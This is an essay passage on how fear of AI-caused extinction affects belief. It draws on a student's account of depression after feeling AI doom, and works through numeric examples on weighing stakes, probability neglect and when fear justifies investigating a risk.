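Carlsmith cautions that it isn't always helpful to make doom more vivid to oneself. A student called Nathan replied with *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, which describes how, about six months earlier, he came to feel that he would die one day and that AI might kill him. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work and put off his exams. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thinks his views on AI safety improved slightly, but says this wasn't worth the harm.

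He had a history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time, so his experience may not be typical. But he also reports that he began to think less clearly, and that feeling his beliefs more strongly has, on balance, made him worse at forming true ones. Fear may direct people's attention to a danger and then leave them less able to assess it, which matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy.

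Nathan suggests that people who can act on a belief without feeling it consider not trying to feel it. A commenter who works on unconventional ideas deliberately keeps belief and feeling apart for a different purpose. To stay motivated, the commenter tries to "alieve" in their own abilities, while keeping their stated beliefs about those abilities as accurate as possible.

### Credence, stakes and attention

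Fear could change how probable a person thinks an AI catastrophe is, how much weight they give to how bad it would be, and how much attention they pay to it. The case for letting fear change the probability is the weakest, because nobody can check fear of extinction against outcomes the way a nurse can check her unease about a patient.

Fear can reasonably change how much weight a person gives to the stakes, because they can know that a catastrophe would kill everyone without having taken in what that means. Suppose a policy would delay useful technology by two years and lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. The policy is worth the delay if extinction is more than 100 times as bad as the delay. Someone who had vaguely assumed that extinction was 50 times as bad would oppose the policy. If a frightening scenario makes them think properly about eight billion deaths, they may decide that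 it is at least 500 times as bad and support the policy, even though their credence is still 5%.

This can turn into probability neglect, which a different version of the policy would reveal. If the same delay lowered the risk only from 5% to 4.99%, extinction would have to be more than 10,000 times as bad as the delay to justify it. A person who thinks it is 500 times as bad but supports both versions is ignoring the probabilities.

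Looking into a possible catastrophe needs the least justification, because an evening of reading takes little effort. Even an unreliable fear can be reason enough to do it, just as people check the kitchen when a smoke alarm goes off even though the cause is usually burnt toast. What people find should then decide whether their credence rises, falls or stays the same. If they are still afraid after looking carefully, that fear is no reason to raise their credence further.
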